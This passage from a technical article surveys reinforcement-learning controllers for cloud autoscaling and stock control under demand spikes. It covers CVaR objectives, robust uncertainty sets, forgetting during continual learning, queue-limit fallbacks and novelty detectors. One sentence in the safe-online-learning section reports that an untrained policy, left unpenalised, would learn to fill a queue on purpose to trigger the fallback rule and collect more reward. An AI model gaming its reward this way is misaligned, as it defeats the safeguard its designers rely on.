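α is the chosen fraction, and the best c is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. For policy A, c is 10, and the formula gives 10 + (0.01 × 490) ÷ 0.05 = 108 again. The direct way to train with this objective is to simulate, say, 1,000 days, keep the worst 50 and adjust the policy to make those cheaper. That wastes 95% of the simulation, and several of the papers cited in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) are about getting more out of each sample.

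An *implicit quantile network* (IQN) uses every run. For each action, it learns the distribution of possible returns instead of only their average. Given a number τ between 0 and 1, it outputs the return that the action has probability τ of falling below. The program can choose actions by their average return, by averaging the outputs over τ from 0 to 1, or by the worst 5% of returns, by averaging only over τ from 0 to 0.05. Designers can therefore change the risk level without retraining.

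*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests this network on a shop where average demand is 3 in about four-fifths of periods and 10 in the rest. After 50,000 training episodes of ten periods each, the average return in the worst 5% of runs was −55.3 with the cautious setting and −57.5 with the neutral one. Caution may not explain all of this small gain, because the cautious setting also had the better overall average, at 90.1% of the best possible figure compared with 86.4%. A neutral policy that had learned its task properly would have had the higher average. Surges were also common in this test, since about nine runs in ten contained at least one.

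Designers must decide which outcomes to rank when a service never stops. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks the costs of individual steps and learns from one continuous run, adjusting its estimate of the threshold c as the policy changes. The method uses tables, so it suits small systems.

Whether CVaR ranks steps or whole days can decide the result. In the earlier example of a yearly spike, eleven extra replicas cost 231,000 a year and prevent a loss of 78. CVaR over the worst 5% of steps gives the spike 20 times its normal weight, which raises the loss to only 1,560. The extra replicas become worthwhile only when the fraction shrinks to about 0.03%, or the worst three hours of the year. If designers rank whole days instead, no fraction is small enough, because the extra replicas cost 634 every day and even the worst day without them loses only 78.

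### Events outside the set

CVaR and robust methods are closely related. Averaging over the worst 5% of outcomes gives the same result as letting an adversary multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 20, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. For policy A, the adversary raises the chance of a spike from 1% to 20%, so the expected cost is 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 10 = 108. But if the model gives a spike zero probability, that probability stays zero whatever the multiplier.

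Many uncertainty sets can't include demands that the original model rules out. The common *divergences*, which measure the distance between models by comparing probabilities outcome by outcome, are infinite if one model allows an outcome that the other excludes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests robust ordering with a demand model that covers 0 to 4 units. A divergence-based set around that model can include models in which a demand of 4 is very likely, but none that allow a demand of 12. A Wasserstein set can include demands that the original model never produced, but only up to the maximum the designers set in the simulator.

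*Beyond Expected Profit* (2026) partly addresses the problem of missing data. Its version of CVaR accounts for both uncertainty in future demand and the chance that the historical sample was unlucky, so a method that performs badly after an uneventful sample scores worse. The paper still assumes that demand has an upper bound.

Suppose the forecast for the ten-replica service is 700 requests per second, and a robust controller keeps enough replicas running to serve the highest load in its set without delay. Load then jumps to 2,100, which is outside the set, with the same start times and scaling limit as before.

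| Highest load in the set | Replicas kept running | Idle share on an ordinary day | Peak backlog after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (the forecast) | 7 | 0% | 147,000 |
| 1,050 (50% above) | 11 | 36% | 90,000 |
| 1,400 (double) | 14 | 50% | 55,500 |
| 2,100 (triple) | 21 | 67% | 0 |

The set that allows loads up to 50% above forecast reduces the backlog, because any spare capacity helps. But a guarantee for loads up to 1,050 gives no limit on the backlog at 2,100, where the policy is as untested as an ordinary one.

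### How much caution to buy

Keeping enough replicas to handle a tripling of demand leaves two thirds of them idle on an ordinary day. Zou, Lu and colleagues, in *OptScaler* (2024), say companies adopted autoscaling instead of permanent peak capacity to avoid this kind of waste. Learned controllers can also achieve reliability through excess capacity, as PPO did on bursts in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

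In the invented example, policy B costs 0.95 more per day on average than A, or about 6%. B would have the lower average cost if spikes fell on more than 1.23% of days (5 ÷ 405), so designers who know the spike rate only roughly have a good reason to choose it without any special objective. If B cost 50 on ordinary days, it would still have the lower CVaR (60 against 108), but its average cost would be more than three times A's. Designers can't judge from CVaR alone whether that increase is worthwhile.

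Some designers limit the risk and then minimise cost. OptScaler, which plans capacity by optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, does this with *chance constraints*. These require a limit to hold with at least a chosen probability. Alipay, a Chinese payment company, runs OptScaler on live services, and Zou and colleagues report over 36% fewer service-level violations than with a leading alternative. The constraints control how often processor use exceeds the limit, but not how far it does so, and a mild overload therefore counts the same as a collapse.

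*Stabilizing Cloud Elastic Scaling with Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Workload Drift* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, caps an autoscaler's expected risk cost. A moderate cap worked best, because a strict one made the policy slow to respond and a loose one made it unstable. The cap applies to an average, so a severe but very rare spike contributes little to it.

Designers can start with past records when choosing the size of the set. For a sports service, the fivefold rise at the World Cup site would be a natural upper limit. Designers may also know more about the direction of a change than its size. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) tests robust stock allocation when demand rises in a known direction by an unknown amount. The rise was modest, since no store's average demand could go from 20 to more than 24.

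### Does practice on varied demand carry over?

Defenders of randomised training reply that a policy doesn't need to practise the exact event. A policy trained on thousands of different patterns can't memorise any of them, so it may learn general behaviour that also works elsewhere. Some robotics results support this. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone balanced a pole while engineers varied its mass and other properties by up to 10%. A policy trained with these variations scored 643 on 1,000 varied tests, compared with 440 for one trained without them. The tests stayed within the training range, though. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) goes further with a single racing policy that drives 100 vehicles it never trained on, but that policy also adapts to each one as it drives.

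The best evidence about demand comes from Temizöz and colleagues, who trained their policy on average demand of up to 12 units per period and then tested it on higher averages. The table compares the policy's cost with that of the capped base-stock rule.

| Average demand | Above the training limit | Policy's cost relative to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8% | −0.4% |
| 15 | 25% | +0.1% |
| 20 | 67% | +6.9% |

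The policy still performed well slightly beyond the conditions it was trained on, then got gradually worse. That is a much milder failure than the unlimited orders that Maggiar and colleagues saw from some of their policies. But the test was easier than a spike, because demand stayed at its new average for thousands of periods and the policy received the true average as an input. In real use, the policy would need an estimate of the average. In an example that Temizöz and colleagues plot, the estimate took about 20 periods to come close to the true value, by which time a five-period surge would be over.

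Xia and colleagues tested whether policies trained entirely in simulation carry over to real network connections. Policies trained with their curriculum did better on recorded traffic conditions than those given ordinary randomised training. On one of the five live connections, however, the sending-rate controller did worse than the rule-based controller, because the network had a longer queue than any in its training.

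A policy can't handle some changes because its network has no input for them. Temizöz and colleagues' network has one input for each possible delivery delay up to ten periods. If a supplier takes eleven periods to deliver, the policy can't produce a valid order, however varied its training was.

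## Can a controller learn while demand is changing?

Designers can't train a policy on every pattern of demand, so some researchers let it keep learning after deployment. This can work when a change lasts for days or returns regularly. Most spikes end long before a policy could learn to handle them, but the controller can switch within minutes to a policy saved from an earlier event of the same kind.

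### Four tasks on a live system

A controller that learns while running has to detect that demand has changed, try out actions again, update its policy from the results, and retain what it learned before. Hamadanian and colleagues built a system that does all four and tested it in simulation on the request-duplication problem described earlier, in which a controller sets how long to wait before sending a copy of a slow request to another server.

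Detecting a change takes time because ordinary demand is noisy. A few busy minutes may be chance or the start of a lasting rise. A sensitive detector reacts early but also raises false alarms, and each false alarm sets off unnecessary experiments.

A controller needs to do some experimenting because a trained policy nearly always picks the action it already scores highest, so it gathers little evidence about the others. In tests by Hamadanian and colleagues, a policy that experimented only at the beginning failed on later workloads, while one that experimented once for each new workload learned to handle them all. Experimenting a little all the time would avoid the need to detect changes, but they found it produced poor policies and was hard to tune.

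Experiments are especially harmful during a spike. An autoscaler that picks at random among −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 replicas adds none on average. In the ten-replica example, its capacity would stay near 1,000 requests per second against a load of 2,100, and the backlog would reach about 330,000 requests in five minutes. With a controller that added replicas as fast as its limit allowed, the backlog peaked at 103,500.

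Updating the policy is slower than in a simulator, because nobody can repeat a live spike to try a different action.

### Why networks forget

Forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a neural network trains further on new conditions. It happens because the network uses the same weights in every situation. A training step that improves the controller's response to today's demand also changes its response to last month's demand, and no data correct that change while last month's demand is absent.

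In their later paper, Hamadanian and colleagues demonstrate this with a maze of nine squares. The shortest route to the exit runs through the centre and gives a total reward of −3. Sometimes the centre contains a trap that subtracts 10 from the reward, and the best route is then a detour with a total reward of −5. The policy's input always includes whether the trap is active.

The policy first trained for 4,000 rounds without the trap and learned the short route. When the trap appeared, it learned the detour and quickly forgot the short route. The trap disappeared 12,000 rounds later, and the policy needed about 2,000 more rounds to recover. A version that stored its decisions in a table forgot nothing, because the table had a separate row for each combination of square and trap setting, and each update changed only one row.

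An autoscaler that trains through eleven quieter months could lose its response to a Christmas rush in the same way. Adding the date as an input would not prevent this, just as information about the trap didn't prevent it in the maze.

### One policy for each workload

Hamadanian and colleagues avoided forgetting by training a separate policy for each workload. A classifier identifies the active workload from how fast requests arrive and how much work each one brings, then selects the matching policy. Training updates only that policy, so the others don't change.

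The simulation had ten servers and replayed requests from a large web company's production cluster, recorded on one day in February 2018. The controller made a decision every half second and needed 728,000 decisions, or about four days, to learn a single workload.

When three workloads alternated, each running for about four days at a time, separate policies did much better than a single policy. Adding the workload's characteristics to the single policy's inputs did not help, because those characteristics covered only a narrow range during each period.

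When the workloads changed about every six minutes, a single policy that received the workload's characteristics did as well as separate policies. Each stretch of training contained all three workloads, so the network did not forget any of them. The classifier also made more mistakes, because some of its information was out of date after each change. Separate policies still performed well if they too received the workload's characteristics, since each learned to handle requests the classifier sent it by mistake. A classifier error rate of 10% generally did no harm.

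However, separate policies do not share what they learn, so training one does not shorten the training of the next. They also need a classifier with a category for the current demand.

### Replaying old data

Another way to prevent forgetting is to store past experience and mix it into later training. Some methods, such as DQN, can learn from data that an older policy collected. A single network could then handle every workload, but its performance depends on which data the controller stores.

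Hamadanian and colleagues tested several kinds of store for past experience. One kept only recent experience, covering 5.8 days if it held the million decisions given in their list of settings. Three workloads took turns of about four days each. By the end of the third, the store no longer held any data from the first, and the network forgot that workload.

Sampling from a store that kept all past experience worked poorly when a new workload appeared late in training. Suppose a service has run for a year on two workloads and a third begins. After a day, the new workload makes up about 0.3% of the stored data, so a random batch of 128 examples would usually contain none of it. Adding a small store of recent experience and drawing half of each batch from it solved this problem.

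The same combination of recent and large stores failed when a workload returned after a long absence, because the recent store no longer contained that workload and the large store consisted mostly of common ones. Keeping a separate store for each workload worked better in this case, but worse than the combination when the rare workload was new. It also requires a way to tell workloads apart, which replay was supposed to make unnecessary.

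None of the replay stores worked well on every schedule, and separate policies were more reliable across schedules. Rare demand is therefore a problem for replay even when the data include it, because the designer still has to decide how often to replay it.

### A general change detector on real traffic

The rotating workloads had clean boundaries that the researchers chose. To see what happens without such boundaries, Hamadanian and colleagues used two recordings of naturally varying load. The load rose and fell smoothly in one and jumped frequently between quiet and busy periods in the other.

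Hamadanian and colleagues compared their classifier with MBCD, a general-purpose change detector that learns to predict the system's next state. When its predictions keep failing, MBCD registers a change in conditions and starts a new policy. With its standard settings, it started hundreds of policies. The researchers then adjusted it until it started about as many as their own system.

Even then, the detector did not separate the workloads. The smooth recording had no sudden change to find, and normal variation made prediction unreliable. In the other recording, the load did not stay at one level long enough to confirm a change, and the detector started new policies at random.

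On the smooth recording, separate policies chosen by the simpler classifier reduced the delay of the slowest requests by an average of 22% compared with a single policy that kept training. The single policy had finished exploring while load was moderate, and it did worst when load was low or high. A policy that is still learning can therefore fail to adapt to slow drift if it has stopped trying new actions.

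On the other recording, delays in busy periods were so much longer than in quiet ones that they dominated the single policy's training. The policy did well when the service was busy and poorly when it was quiet. If rewards vary this much, learning from spikes can worsen performance under ordinary load.

The comparison favoured the classifier in two ways. Hamadanian and colleagues had fitted it to the same recordings, so it started with suitable categories, two for one recording and three for the other. The general detector also came with a different learning algorithm, which may explain part of its poor result. The test shows that knowledge of the system helps separate familiar kinds of load, but it did not include any kind of load outside the classifier's categories.

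### Holding old decisions in place

The later method by Hamadanian and colleagues, called locally constrained policy optimization (LCPO), uses one network and needs no categories. It needs only a measure of how different two demand conditions are. Each update works as follows:

1. Collect a batch of recent experience.
2. From a store of past situations, pick some in which demand was clearly different from the recent batch.
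3. Calculate the change in the network's weights that would most improve the reward on the recent batch.
4. Adjust and shrink that change until the policy's choices in the old situations stay almost the same.

In the fourth step, the limit on the update is

average divergence(old action probabilities, new action probabilities) ≤ c

The average covers the past situations picked in step 2, and c is a small number that the designers choose. The divergence is zero if the update leaves the probabilities unchanged. In this way the network behaves more like the table in the maze example, where learning about one condition did not affect the others.

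LCPO preserves what the current policy would do in the old situations. It does not copy the actions stored with them, because many of those actions date from when the policy was still learning. So if a spike ends before the policy has learned to handle it, LCPO preserves the half-learned response until the next spike.

Hamadanian and colleagues tested the method on two workloads from the same web company, with ten training runs for each controller. The table shows the delay of the slowest requests, so lower is better. The ± values are 95% confidence ranges.

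| Controller | Workload 1 | Workload 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LCPO, three settings | 1,048 to 1,076 | 586 to 617 |
| A2C, with no protection against forgetting | 1,716 ± 710 | 604 ± 109 |
| DQN with stored experience | 1,701 ± 47 | 633 ± 7 |
| General change detector (MBCD) | 1,701 ± 112 | 678 ± 38 |
| Best policy trained offline on all the data | 984 | 509 |

On the first workload, LCPO's delay was more than a third lower than the other online methods' and within 10% of the offline policy's. On the second, LCPO and A2C performed too similarly to tell apart, and one of LCPO's three settings had a slightly higher average delay than A2C. Protection against forgetting therefore appears to help more on some workloads than on others.

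These scores exclude an initial period in which the controllers could experiment without penalty, so they measure how well a controller eventually performs, not what its customers experience while it learns. LCPO also requires changes in demand to be visible in the measurements, and a data spike may not be.

The store of past situations can be small. Hamadanian and colleagues also ran robot-control simulations, in which storing 500 of at least 8 million situations was enough. They expect more complicated demand to require a larger store.

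### Retraining a cloud autoscaler

A controller for request duplication chooses among seven waiting times. In *AWARE*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied the larger problem of setting both the number of replicas and each replica's processor and memory limits. They first measured how much worse FIRM, an existing learned autoscaler, performs after a change. FIRM's reward combines how well a service meets its targets with how fully it uses its resources.

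| Change after training | Loss of reward | Episodes of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A different application | 45.6% | about 230 |
| Load rises from low to high | 21.8% | about 107 |
| Load falls from high to low | 19.9% | about 98 |
| Larger files | 12.8% | about 70 |

An episode here is 100 decisions, so adapting to a higher load took about 10,700 decisions. The 45.6% loss came from moving the policy to another application, and the loss from a change in load was less than half as large.

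A policy trained from scratch on a live service caused about 56 times as many service-level violations as a rule-based controller in the first 100 episodes, and it needed around 400 episodes to outperform it. Qiu and colleagues therefore had the rule-based controller run the service while the policy trained on the records, until the policy's reward matched the controller's and it could take over. This cut violations during training by a factor of 16.9.

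To shorten retraining, they used *meta-learning*, which trains a program on many tasks so that it can learn a new one faster. A second network condenses 20 recorded episodes from a service into 64 numbers that describe how the service responds to resources and how its load varies. The autoscaler receives these numbers as extra inputs. Services that behave alike get similar numbers, so the policy can start from what worked for a similar service.

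Qiu and colleagues trained this system on 800 artificial applications, built from 16 common types of cloud task, and tested it on 200 others. It adapted 5.5 times as fast as an autoscaler that simply started from the old policy's weights. If the same ratio applied to the 230 episodes in the table, they would fall to about 42.

The 200 test applications came from the same 16 building blocks as the training set, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that services outside the range of the training set would still need full training. The second network also uses only the episodes with the highest rewards, because including poor ones made the results worse. Episodes ruined by a spike would probably be excluded, so the description may contain little information about spikes.

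A separate program decides when to retrain. At the end of each episode, it starts retraining if the average of recent rewards is too low or their spread is too wide, and stops once both are acceptable. In tests with changes in load and request size, this controller had about a third as many violations as a policy that was never retrained, and its reward stayed within 3.6% of a fully retrained policy's. When the threshold was too strict, retraining never stopped.

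Such a trigger responds to poor results, whatever their cause. If load triples instantly, even a perfect policy has violations while new replicas start, so the trigger could begin retraining when nothing is wrong with the policy.

These results are from 2023. In 2026, Khilji and colleagues froze a learned autoscaler and saw cost rise. This also suggests that continued learning matters, but the policy may not have finished learning when they froze it.

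### Learning from stock levels nobody tried

Controllers that learn by trial and error need many decisions partly because they see only the result of the action they took each time. In stock control, a controller can use one day's sales to work out what many other decisions would have cost. Amiri, Sinclair and Udenio (2026), in *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times*, combine this extra information with change detection. Their algorithms learn one number, the target stock level in a base-stock rule, instead of the weights of a neural network.

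Suppose a shop fills its shelf to 20 units and sells 12. It can work out that stocking 15 would have met the same demand and left five fewer units unsold. If it sells all 20, demand may have been exactly 20 or much higher, so the shop can calculate the result of stocking less, but not of stocking more. If customers wait for missing goods instead of leaving, the shop sees all the demand and can evaluate every stock level.

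The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the range from zero to a chosen maximum into candidate levels, and keep them all as possible answers.
2. Use the highest remaining level, and calculate from the sales what each other level would have cost, as far as the data allow.
3. Remove the levels whose average cost is clearly above the lowest.
4. Compare each level's average cost in different stretches of time. If two averages differ by more than their combined margins of error, conclude that demand has changed, discard the data and start again with every candidate.

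If unserved customers leave, the algorithm also has to check the high stock levels it has removed, because a rise in demand could make one of them the best. When deliveries are immediate, it does this by occasionally stocking up to the maximum for a while. When deliveries take time, that would interrupt its cost estimates too often, so it checks whether cost is still falling at the highest level in use. If it is, the best level can't be lower, because the cost curve is bowl-shaped.

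Amiri and colleagues prove limits on *regret*, the extra cost compared with a planner who always uses the best base-stock level for current demand. If customers wait, or if deliveries are immediate, regret grows no faster than about

√(S × T)

where T is the number of periods and S the number of stretches between changes in demand. The formula leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. With four stretches, going from 400 to 1,600 periods doubles the total regret from 40 to 80 units, so the average per period halves. But if demand changes every ten periods, S grows along with T and the average never falls. The limit is weaker when customers leave and deliveries take time.

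The algorithm doesn't need to know S in advance, but the proof requires demand to keep the same distribution between abrupt changes, to be independent of the orders, and to have some chance of being zero in any period. Planners also have to know an upper limit on the best level. If an unprecedented surge needed more stock than this limit, the algorithm would never try a high enough level.

The constants in the proof can also make detection slow. Suppose a shop gets immediate deliveries, a leftover unit costs $1 a day, a unit that a customer has to wait for costs $4, and daily demand varies by about 10 units. After n days, the proof's 95% margin of error is about $936 ÷ √n, so the algorithm would need about 350 days of data on each side of a change to detect a $100 rise in average daily cost. Proofs that cover every permitted case often have such wide margins. A shop could use narrower margins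 and react sooner, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

A restart deliberately discards old data so that they don't distort new estimates. This suits a permanent change, such as a competitor closing down. It is wasteful for a yearly rush, because the algorithm has to start learning from scratch when the rush begins, when it ends, and again the following year. Hamadanian and colleagues' separate policies would suit a yearly rush better.

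### Twenty decisions

A controller that acts every 15 seconds makes 20 decisions in a five-minute spike. If replicas take a minute to start, the last four decisions have no effect before the spike ends. That leaves 16 decisions the controller can learn from, or about three for each of five possible actions.

The next table converts the earlier results to the same interval. The times for the FIRM autoscaler are only illustrative, because they assume one decision every 15 seconds.

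| Event or task | Decisions | Time at one decision per 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute spike | 20 | 5 minutes |
| One episode, after which AWARE checks the rewards | 100 | 25 minutes |
| Football match on the World Cup site | about 720 | 3 hours |
| Retraining for a new application, if 5.5 times faster | about 4,200 | 17 hours |
| Retraining after load rises | about 10,700 | 45 hours |
| Retraining for a new application | about 23,000 | 4 days |
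| Learning one workload in the duplication tests | 728,000 | 126 days |

The last task took only about four days in the original tests because that controller acted every half second. Deciding more often would not help an autoscaler as much, because it would still have to wait for replicas to start before it could measure the result.

A five-minute spike would usually end before AWARE's first check. Even the three-hour football match lasted only about seven episodes, and retraining took 107. Retraining would have to be about 15 times as fast to finish by the end of the match, and the new policy would be most useful at the start.

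Retraining takes 45 hours, so a controller has time to benefit from it when a change in demand lasts longer than that. After a permanent rise in load, a service might perform poorly for two days and then run well for months. A five-day surge, as long as the advertising campaign that Bodík and colleagues recorded, would leave about three days after retraining. Traffic that grows by 3% a month changes by only 0.2% in 45 hours, so the controller can easily keep up if it continues to try new actions.

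When an event recurs, a controller can select a saved policy, which is much faster than training a new one. In the duplication tests, separate policies worked well even when the workload changed every six minutes. A shop could keep a policy for its yearly sale and switch to it as soon as a classifier recognised the pattern. A one-day sale provides only 5,760 decisions, though, so the policy would need two sales to complete 10,700.

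When a controller encounters a new kind of spike that lasts only minutes, it has no saved policy for it and not enough time to train one. The service then depends on the policy already in place, or on a system that detects unfamiliar conditions and switches to a fallback rule.

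## Can a controller detect unfamiliar demand and hand over to a simple rule?

There are two reasons to hand control from a policy to a fallback rule: the system may be in a dangerous state, or the policy may be facing conditions unlike those in its training. Either can occur without the other. Queues can grow long under familiar demand if the policy makes a mistake, and demand can be entirely new before any queue has formed. A limit on queue length can trigger the fallback whatever the cause, but only after queues have grown. A novelty detector, which flags observations unlike the training data, can raise an alarm earlier, but it can also do so when nothing is wrong.

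### A limit on queue length

*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) proposed a safeguard for policies that learn on a live system. The paper's policy chose which of ten simulated servers should handle each request and how long to wait before sending a duplicate to another server. When any queue reached 100 requests, a fallback rule took over until every queue was empty. The rule sent each new request to the shortest queue and made no duplicates.

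Ideally, the safeguard would switch to the fallback rule whenever requests arrive faster than the servers can handle them in the long run. That is hard to measure directly, so Mao and colleagues use the length of the longest queue instead. They also penalise the policy for all the time the fallback rule is in control. Without the penalty, an untrained policy would learn to fill a queue quickly to trigger the rule, which earns more reward than the policy's own random actions.

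In their test, they suddenly changed the mix of request sizes, doubled the request rate, and shuffled the speeds of the servers. The longest queue passed 100 after each change but stayed below 300. Without the safeguard, queues grew without limit early in training. The fallback rule was able to empty the queues, so the doubled load must have been within the servers' total capacity, and the test did not include a spike too large for them.

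Hamadanian and colleagues used a version of this safeguard for their request-duplication controller. The default rule took over and stopped all duplicates when any queue passed 50, and it returned control when all queues were below 3. Without the safeguard, some training runs never recovered. Once queues were long enough, every request waited longer than 300 milliseconds, the longest time limit the policy could set, so every request was duplicated unless the policy switched duplicates off. While the policy was still learning to do that, the queues kept growing to lengths not yet covered in its training.

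The gap between the two thresholds prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth. Suppose a server can finish 100 requests per second, and it receives 90 under the default rule, which sends no duplicates, and 110 under the policy, which does. With a single threshold of 50, the default rule would bring the queue just below 50, the policy would push it up again, and the queue would stay near 50. With thresholds of 50 and 3, the default rule drains the queue for about five seconds, and the policy takes another five to refill it. The average queue is then about 26, and the policy always restarts from short queues, which are more familiar to it. The service must reach the lower threshold in ordinary operation. If its queues normally hold five requests, a lower threshold of 3 would never return control to the policy.

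A safeguard also keeps the policy from practicing in dangerous states. In a second test, on video streaming, Hamadanian and colleagues let the policy choose the picture quality only while the viewer's device had more than a set amount of video stored, and a default rule chose it the rest of the time. To give the policy experience of running low on video, they fed it readings that understated how much was stored. They gradually lowered the limit until the policy had full control, and the safeguard did not harm its final performance. The method works because the rate at which stored video runs out is easy to calculate. A backlog in a web service would be harder to fake, because long queues also change delays and error rates.

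### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing networks

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as unfamiliar for a policy. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a transition from one state to the next is out of distribution if its probability differs between training and real use. By this definition, the sudden spike from 80 to 240 requests a minute in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark was unfamiliar. A detector that checks each load reading separately would miss it because both loads lay within the training range of 30 to 250.

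*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) reports an early test of novelty detection. It compares three signals for switching from Pensieve, a learned controller that picks the quality of each few seconds of streamed video, to a simple rule based on how much video the device has stored. Pensieve did better than the rule when network speeds resembled its training data, but usually did worse when they didn't, sometimes even worse than random choices.

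The input-novelty detector compares recent network speeds with the training data. At each step, it calculates the average and standard deviation of the last ten speeds. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the training examples, then classifies the five latest pairs together (30 pairs for artificial data). The system switches to the rule after three samples in a row fall outside the boundary. Including the standard deviation helps the detector catch sudden changes. If a reading of 2,100 follows nine readings of 700, the average rises only to 840, but the standard deviation jumps from 0 to 420.

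To measure policy disagreement, the researchers trained five copies of the policy on the same data, with different random starting weights. In familiar situations, the copies should assign similar probabilities to each action. The program measures how far each copy's probabilities are from the average, discards the two most extreme copies, and adds up the other three distances. Value disagreement is calculated the same way, using five networks that estimate the future reward of a single policy. With either signal, the system switches to the simple rule when the fluctuation in disagreement over the last five steps is too large several times in a row.

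A detector could do well on unfamiliar data by always switching to the rule. To prevent this, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds for the two disagreement signals so that both systems matched the input-novelty system on familiar data. On that data, all three systems did better than the rule but worse than Pensieve alone.

The researchers had six sets of network speeds, two from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. Training on one set and testing on another gives 30 mismatched pairs. All three signals improved on Pensieve's worst, average and median results. Input novelty had the best worst-case and average results, and value disagreement had the best maximum. Policy disagreement did worst overall. Its median was slightly the highest, but its average was below that of random choices, so it must have failed badly on a minority of the pairs.

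Rotman and colleagues suspect that the copies learn different but equally good strategies, so their outputs differ even on familiar data. Calibration then sets a high threshold, and real changes go undetected. The input-novelty detector was also the quickest to train, taking less than eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each copy of the policy and four hours for each value network.

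Network speeds in this test were unfamiliar throughout each video. Switching a few segments late did little harm because each video had 240 segments, and the system never needed to return control to the policy. With a brief load spike, it would be much more important to switch promptly and to return control afterward.

### Eight detectors compared

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated game in which a policy lands a spacecraft. Each detector learned from 30 undisturbed runs. In the test runs, a disturbance such as sensor noise, a stuck engine or delayed readings began a third of the way through. There were nine kinds of disturbance, with 20 runs of each. The table shows averages over all nine for five of the detectors.

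| What the detector measures | Ranking score | False alarms when it catches 95% of disturbed steps | Steps before the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |
| Patterns in recent readings | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
| How rare similar readings were in training | 0.73 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement among predictions of the next state | 0.72 | 64% | 132 |
| Distance from the average reading | 0.65 | 74% | 109 |

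The ranking score is the chance that the detector scores a disturbed step as more unusual than an undisturbed one from the same part of a run. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the last column, each detector used a fixed threshold based on undisturbed data, and a run with no alarm counted as 334 steps.

These results only partly agree with Rotman and colleagues' ranking. Their novelty detector also looked for patterns in recent readings, an approach that clearly beat ensemble disagreement here. However, disagreement beat the simple distance from the average, so not every novelty detector is better than every ensemble. The networks in this ensemble predicted the next state, whereas Rotman and colleagues' networks chose actions or estimated rewards, so the comparison cannot show whether policy disagreement is still the weakest signal.

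The detector with the highest ranking score was the slowest to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score from a sample of undisturbed data, so many disturbances triggered it only late in the run or never. A short delay can be misleading too, because a detector that raises many false alarms will soon raise one by chance after a disturbance.

Detector performance also depended heavily on the type of disturbance. A sudden shift of all readings to a new range was the disturbance most like a load spike. The detector based on rare readings flagged it at once, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.6% when it caught 95% of disturbed steps. The detector that ranked best on gradual drift took 326 steps on average to raise an alarm. No detector scored above 0.70 on delayed readings, which look normal individually. The sudden shift was an easy case because Mittag and colleagues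 added it to recordings afterwards, so the policy never reacted to it. In a live autoscaler, the policy's response would also change the readings.

One of the other detectors had a high score of 0.90 when the researchers compared steps after the disturbance with earlier steps. Its score fell to 0.54 when they compared the same part of disturbed and undisturbed runs, because its readings rose towards the end of every run. An autoscaler's detector could get an inflated score in the same way if all the spikes in the test came in the evening and most of the ordinary examples came from the night.

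### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 step in 10,000 belongs to a true spike. A detector catches 99% of spike steps and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. A million steps, or about 174 days at one step every 15 seconds, contain 100 spike steps:

correct alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alarms that are correct: 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000, the same as the rate of spike steps, for half its alarms to be correct. The LunarLander detectors had much higher rates. At 38%, only about one alarm in 4,000 would be correct, and even at the 0.6% rate for sudden shifts, only 1.6% would be. A limit on queue length largely avoids the problem, because a long queue does harm whatever caused it.

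How much false alarms matter depends on the response. The detector in the example raises about 58 a day, too many for a person to investigate carefully. They are a much smaller problem if the response is an automatic switch to a fallback rule. If each alarm activates the rule for five minutes, or 20 steps, the rule runs for about 18% of ordinary time (1 − 0.99²⁰). If it performs 10% worse than the policy, the average loss is 1.8%.

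Requiring several alarms in a row before switching can prevent most false switches. Suppose the 100 spike steps form five spikes of 20 steps each, and the system switches after three consecutive alarms. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, so the system makes about one false switch every 174 days. It still detects 97% of spikes within three steps (0.99³) and nearly all the rest soon after. About five out of six switches are correct.

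But false alarms are seldom independent. An unusual but harmless hour can produce many, and Rotman and colleagues' detector reuses most of the same readings from one step to the next. Suppose the false-alarm rate is still 1%, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed immediately by another. New runs of false alarms then begin at 0.2% of steps, and 64% of them (0.8 × 0.8) last at least three steps. In a million steps, the system makes about 1,280 false switches instead of the one expected if false alarms were independent, and only about one switch in 260 is correct.

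Waiting also delays the response. Two more alarms take 30 seconds, and a spike shorter than three steps would never trigger the switch.

### Adding capacity instead of switching

Another option is to respond to unfamiliar demand with extra capacity. Meng, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level ML Based Burst-Aware Autoscaling for SLO Assurance and Cost Efficiency*, built an autoscaler called BAScaler that does this in four steps:

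1. A neural network forecasts a range for future load, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.
2. A detector compares actual load with earlier forecasts. Roughly speaking, it declares a burst if load has been more than 10% outside the range for most of the last few readings, or if the middle forecast was too far off.
3. During a burst, a simpler formula extends the latest change in load and adds a margin based on its own recent errors.
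4. A model of the service's response times then finds the smallest number of replicas that should meet the promised limit.

For example, if load has just risen from 500 to 700, the simpler formula predicts 900. With a margin of 100, BAScaler would provide enough replicas for 1,000.

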